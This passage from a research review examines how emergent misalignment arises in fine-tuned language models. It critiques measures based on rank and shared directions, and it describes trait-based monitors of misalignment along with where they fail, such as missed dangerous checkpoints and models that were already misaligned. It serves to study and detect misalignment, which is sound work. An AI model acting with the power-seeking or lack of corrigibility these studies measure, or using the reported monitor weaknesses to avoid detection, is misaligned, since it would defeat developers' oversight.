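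But this share reflects all the variation in the activations, including differences in topic, length and wording unrelated to harm. The matrix holds the fine-tuned model's activations, not their change from the original model, and the formula does not subtract the mean. Gulati and Raval do not compare the share with that of the original model or a harmless fine-tune.

An ordinary spectrum can give the same figure. In a layer with 2,560 dimensions whose eigenvalues fall as 1/i, the ten largest hold 35% of the variance. If the squared length of the mean activation equals the total variance and the activations are not centred, the mean adds one direction as large as all the others combined, and the top ten components hold 67% of the average squared length. A mean of this size is realistic, since in Wang's healthy fine-tune the mean accounted for 37% of the average squared length. Pure noise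 would be a poor baseline, because its top ten components would hold less than 2% and every real model would look low-dimensional beside it.

Gulati and Raval's other results also suggest that the share doesn't track misalignment. The share was similar for every adapter rank they tried, but the misalignment score on image questions rose from 39 out of 100 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256.

Their dataset has both a safe and a harmful answer for each picture and question, so a good control would need no new data. Training a second model on the safe answers and computing the same share would show how much of the concentration is due to harm. They fine-tuned on harmless data only to repair the misaligned model, which lowered its score from 71 to 41. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) makes a similar measurement more carefully. It centres the activation differences, checks the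 subspaces by resampling and compares their overlap with that of random subspaces.

Nghiem and colleagues, whose monitor is described in the section on null models, also report that fine-tuning moves activations within a small subspace. For each of four models, they measured the average shift in activations after each of 12 training runs. The top principal component accounted for 37% to 78% of the variance between these shifts, and the top five accounted for at least 97%. With random shifts of the same lengths, the top component rarely accounted for more than 13% to 24%.

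Twelve shifts are too few to reveal much about dimension, though, especially as they came from four datasets with three seeds each. If the seeds agreed perfectly and the four datasets moved the model by equal amounts in four unrelated directions, centring would leave three dimensions. The top component would then hold 33% of the variance, and the top five would hold all of it. Mistral's 37% is barely above that 33%, while Gemma's 78% is well above it. One of the four datasets was harmless school maths, so even a real concentration would reflect fine-tuning in general rather than misalignment.

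### What a rank-1 adapter guarantees

Some researchers induce emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which makes low rank even less informative. The adapter adds the product of two vectors, b and a, to one weight matrix W:

$$W'x = Wx + s\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

Here, s is a fixed scale. The added term lies along b for every input x, so the weight change and the immediate change in that matrix's output both have rank 1. The same would be true if the adapter had taught the model French.

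Later layers normalise the activations, mix information between tokens and apply nonlinear functions, so a push along b can become changes in different directions for different inputs. Measuring the rank of the activation change in these layers can therefore be informative, but the result needs to be compared with that of a harmless rank-1 adapter.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared b with the average difference between Qwen2.5-14B's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding either vector to the original model made it misbehave. The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.04, but the cosine between the changes they caused in later layers was 0.42.

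### A direction that carries over between fine-tunes

The average difference between misaligned and aligned answers was the basis of Soligo and colleagues' main result. With v̂ for this direction scaled to length 1, they removed it from each activation h:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

They extracted v̂ from a model trained on bad medical advice with nine rank-1 adapters. Removing it from that model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11% to 1%. They then removed the same direction from a second model, which was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports with rank-32 adapters throughout the network, and the rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. They also took the original chat model and added a vector extracted in the same way, which made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

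This is much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than two similar ranks, which could come from entirely different directions. Testing a direction from one run on another is a kind of held-out test, because noise specific to the first run's prompts or seed would be unlikely to affect the second. Removing the direction also changed what the model wrote, whereas a rank only describes a matrix.

Nadaf fixed the directions before any harmful training. Removing the "persona" subspace, described earlier, from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

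Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the removal did not selectively prevent misalignment. The random subspace did not account for a matching share of the activations, and removing a heavily used subspace may do more damage of every kind. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after training, while the model was generating text, misalignment fell by just 36%.

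Nadaf also compared the activation shifts of three misaligned models trained on different kinds of advice. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Harmless fine-tunes would be a stricter baseline than random adapters. Nghiem and colleagues found that maths training and bad medical advice moved activations in Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction, within the space of traits the study tracked. The two shifts differed mainly in size.

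Misaligned models may also share particular attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model towards the fine-tuned model's misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of the top five cut the financial model's misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%, while restoring randomly chosen heads from the same layers gave 55.3%. The medical model's rate fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. These rates come from only nine prompts with 16 answers each, but in every model, restoring the top five heads reduced misalignment more than restoring any of the ten random sets.

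Within each study, all the fine-tunes started from the same base model, so the direction they share may already have been present in that model. The results don't show that unrelated models would develop the same direction.

### When centring creates opposite directions

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that harmful fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment rather than adding anything new. As part of the evidence, Giordani compared gradients from insecure code with gradients from the same code framed as teaching material, a framing that earlier work had found not to cause misalignment. After mean-centring, gradients from the same dataset were similar, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani interprets this as evidence of opposing learning signals.

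Centring can produce that pattern by itself. If the two datasets are the same size, subtracting their joint mean gradient makes their average gradients exact opposites, however similar they were before. Suppose the averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the joint mean, (10, 0), removes the component they share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which reflect only the real difference between the datasets and have a cosine of −1.

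Nadaf's measurements on another Qwen model suggest that the shared part is large. The first training step on either version of the code raised the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it more, but only by about 7% of the shared effect. The first step on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misalignment than the first step on insecure code.

### Shared directions in the weights

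*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* makes a similar claim about weights. It reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produces weight changes with fairly high cosine similarity and overlapping subspaces, and that models interpolated between two misaligned fine-tunes remain coherent and misaligned. It concludes that training on these datasets leads to the same set of harmful directions.

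The abstract doesn't mention a comparison with harmless fine-tunes, which also overlap when they start from the same model. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) measured this in an image encoder fine-tuned separately on eight datasets. The overlap was 0.144 between the fine-tunes on satellite images and on car models, and 0.338 between those on two datasets of digits, compared with 0.018 for random subspaces. An overlap many times above chance is therefore normal for training runs that start from the same model.

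In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), ordinary supervised training and two close variants changed language models' attention weights in nearly the same leading directions, typically within 7 to 8 degrees, while DPO was 55 degrees away. A paper claiming that harmful training has its own subspace would need to show that harmful runs overlap more with each other than with harmless runs of the same method, format and length.

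The argument from interpolation has the same gap, because interpolating between two models trained to give harmless legal and medical advice might also produce a coherent, harmless adviser, even if the models don't occupy any special region of weight space.

Even a real direction in the activations may be hard to find in the weights. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients during training, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it removed.

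### A sharp turn at the onset

In 2025 Turner and colleagues reported a sudden transition while training models with a single rank-1 adapter. As *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises it, the misalignment directions formed within a narrow window of training steps, in several model families and sizes. The signature is a rotation of the adapter's vectors. With v_t for such a vector at step t, one computes

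$$r_t=\cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and r is −1. If it reverses direction, r is +1, so a sharp turn appears as a spike in r.

No spectral measure of the weight change could detect this rotation. A rank-1 update has only one nonzero singular value, so its PR, stable rank and effective rank are exactly 1 before, during and after the rotation.

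A rise in r doesn't always mean a turn, either. Once learning has finished, the vector may only jitter around a fixed point. If the jitter at each step is independent and of equal size, r averages +0.5 because both differences contain the same error from step t. A slowdown in learning could therefore raise r from −1 to +0.5 without any turn.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the signature follows behaviour when training alternates between harmful and harmless data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs used risky answers, then safe, then risky again, and others used safe, then risky, then safe. They computed r from checkpoints five steps apart, leaving out the smallest movements, and measured behaviour every 25 steps with 50 answers to each of eight questions.

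The misaligned behaviour replicated. In the rank-1 runs, r spiked around step 200 of the first risky phase, but Rao and colleagues found no correlation between the spike and the misalignment rate. In later phases r rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison is imperfect because the behaviour curve they compare with the spike comes from runs with rank-32 adapters on all target modules, but they report no consistent pattern in either set-up.

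Their most useful result concerns a confound in their data. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky answers again. They later noticed the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the models could become misaligned again.

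The study covers one base model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't rule out a real transition in Turner and colleagues' runs. It is still good evidence that a spike in r can't serve as a general marker of onset.

Any such marker would also have to work despite large differences between runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned several large models on insecure code for 40 steps. Qwen3-235B's last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by their last safe checkpoint. A signature that appears as the model learns the task could therefore come before misalignment in most runs even if the two are unrelated.

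The behavioural curve also needs a benign baseline. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that some problems, such as hallucination, increase after any fine-tuning, so it subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code.

### Monitoring named traits

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor tracks seven traits rather than a general change in geometry. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each trait's direction, they ran the original model with system prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, then took the average difference in activations.

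Every ten training steps, the monitor averages the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measures how far this average has moved along each of seven directions. A regression model, fitted to earlier runs with known behaviour, converts these measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

The table compares this with other inputs on the same 468 checkpoints.

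| Input | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven principal components | Random forest | 58.5% | 0% | 0.941 |
| Seven principal components | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the average shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
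| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The best trait monitor clearly beats the best one based on principal components. But much of its advantage comes from the random forest, which can learn thresholds and combinations of traits. With linear regression, the principal components do slightly better. The traits are easier to interpret, though, since a developer can see which ones changed.

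The monitor also distinguished the effects of harmful content from those of ordinary training. In the paired extreme-sports runs described earlier, harmless training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Without refitting, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

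The alarm rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

The monitor also depends heavily on its calibration data. When fitted without any harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on harmful advice. Leaving out the extreme-sports data as well raised this to 68%. The monitor also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model, which seriously limits its use when fine-tuning a model of unknown history.

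### The shape of a weight change

Existing spectral monitors for harmful fine-tuning examine weight changes, not activations. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a small Llama model. Paul computed each adapter's stable rank, effective rank and other features, including the cosines between its leading directions and those of a typical healthy adapter. A classifier separated healthy from harmful adapters perfectly.

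However, the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, while Paul made the main harmful group by DPO with reversed preferences, so the training method alone could explain the separation. In the study of reasoning training above, where nothing was harmful, the average effective rank of the weight changes was about 16 after supervised training and 24.5 after DPO. Paul's classifier also failed on adapters built from steering vectors, rating every one healthier than every DPO adapter.

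The study also makes a fairer comparison, between DPO adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences and those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences. The classifier again made no errors, but the test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random score would order them perfectly one time in ten. The DPO adapters also share a seed and differ mainly in their number of training steps, so they are not independent runs.

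Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ran a much better controlled test on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained pairs of adapters on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same seed, one to comply with harmful requests and the other to refuse them. Spectral statistics modelled on Paul's reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on these pairs, and between 0.63 and 0.66 in three other settings.

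The paper's own method uses the direction of the weight change. It averages the weight changes of known harmful runs and those of known harmless runs, then finds the mixture of the two averages that best fits an unknown change. The coefficient on the harmful average gives the score, which reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the matched pairs. On the same adapters, direction was far more useful than the spread of singular values for detecting compliance with harmful requests, though this is not the same task as detecting emergent misalignment.

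*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) found something similar for full fine-tuning, using data that included bad medical and risky financial advice. It measured how much the weight change overlapped with directions to which the model's alignment is especially sensitive. The overlap was substantially lower for harmless datasets than for harmful ones.

### The comparison nobody has published

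No published study appears to compare the PR or effective rank of activations in emergently misaligned models with those in matched benign fine-tunes. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell whether misalignment raises, lowers or does not change these measures.

Nadaf reports a PR in connection with misalignment, but it describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. The curvature had a PR of 3.55 across eight weight directions built from the updates of misaligned models, and 7.12 across eight random directions. Harmless fine-tuning might also favour a few steep directions, so the comparison should also include directions built from the updates of harmlessly fine-tuned models.

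*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* uses principal components in a way that may be more promising. The study computes the main components of the training prompts' activations before any harmful fine-tuning, then measures how much the evaluation prompts overlap with them. This overlap, which again depends on the directions of the components, could help explain which answers later became misaligned.

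The missing comparison would be easy to run. Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports experiment already has 12 dangerous and 12 harmless runs, paired by model, seed and training prompts. If the corrected PR were lower in the dangerous run of all 12 pairs, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of about 0.0005. The researchers would need to keep the activations for each prompt, because averaging over prompts discards the spread that the PR measures. They would also need more than the 115 prompts used for monitoring, since the correction doesn't reduce random error. They would also need to check that the dangerous and harmless answers were similar in length, or they could repeat the mistake Rao and colleagues found in their own data.
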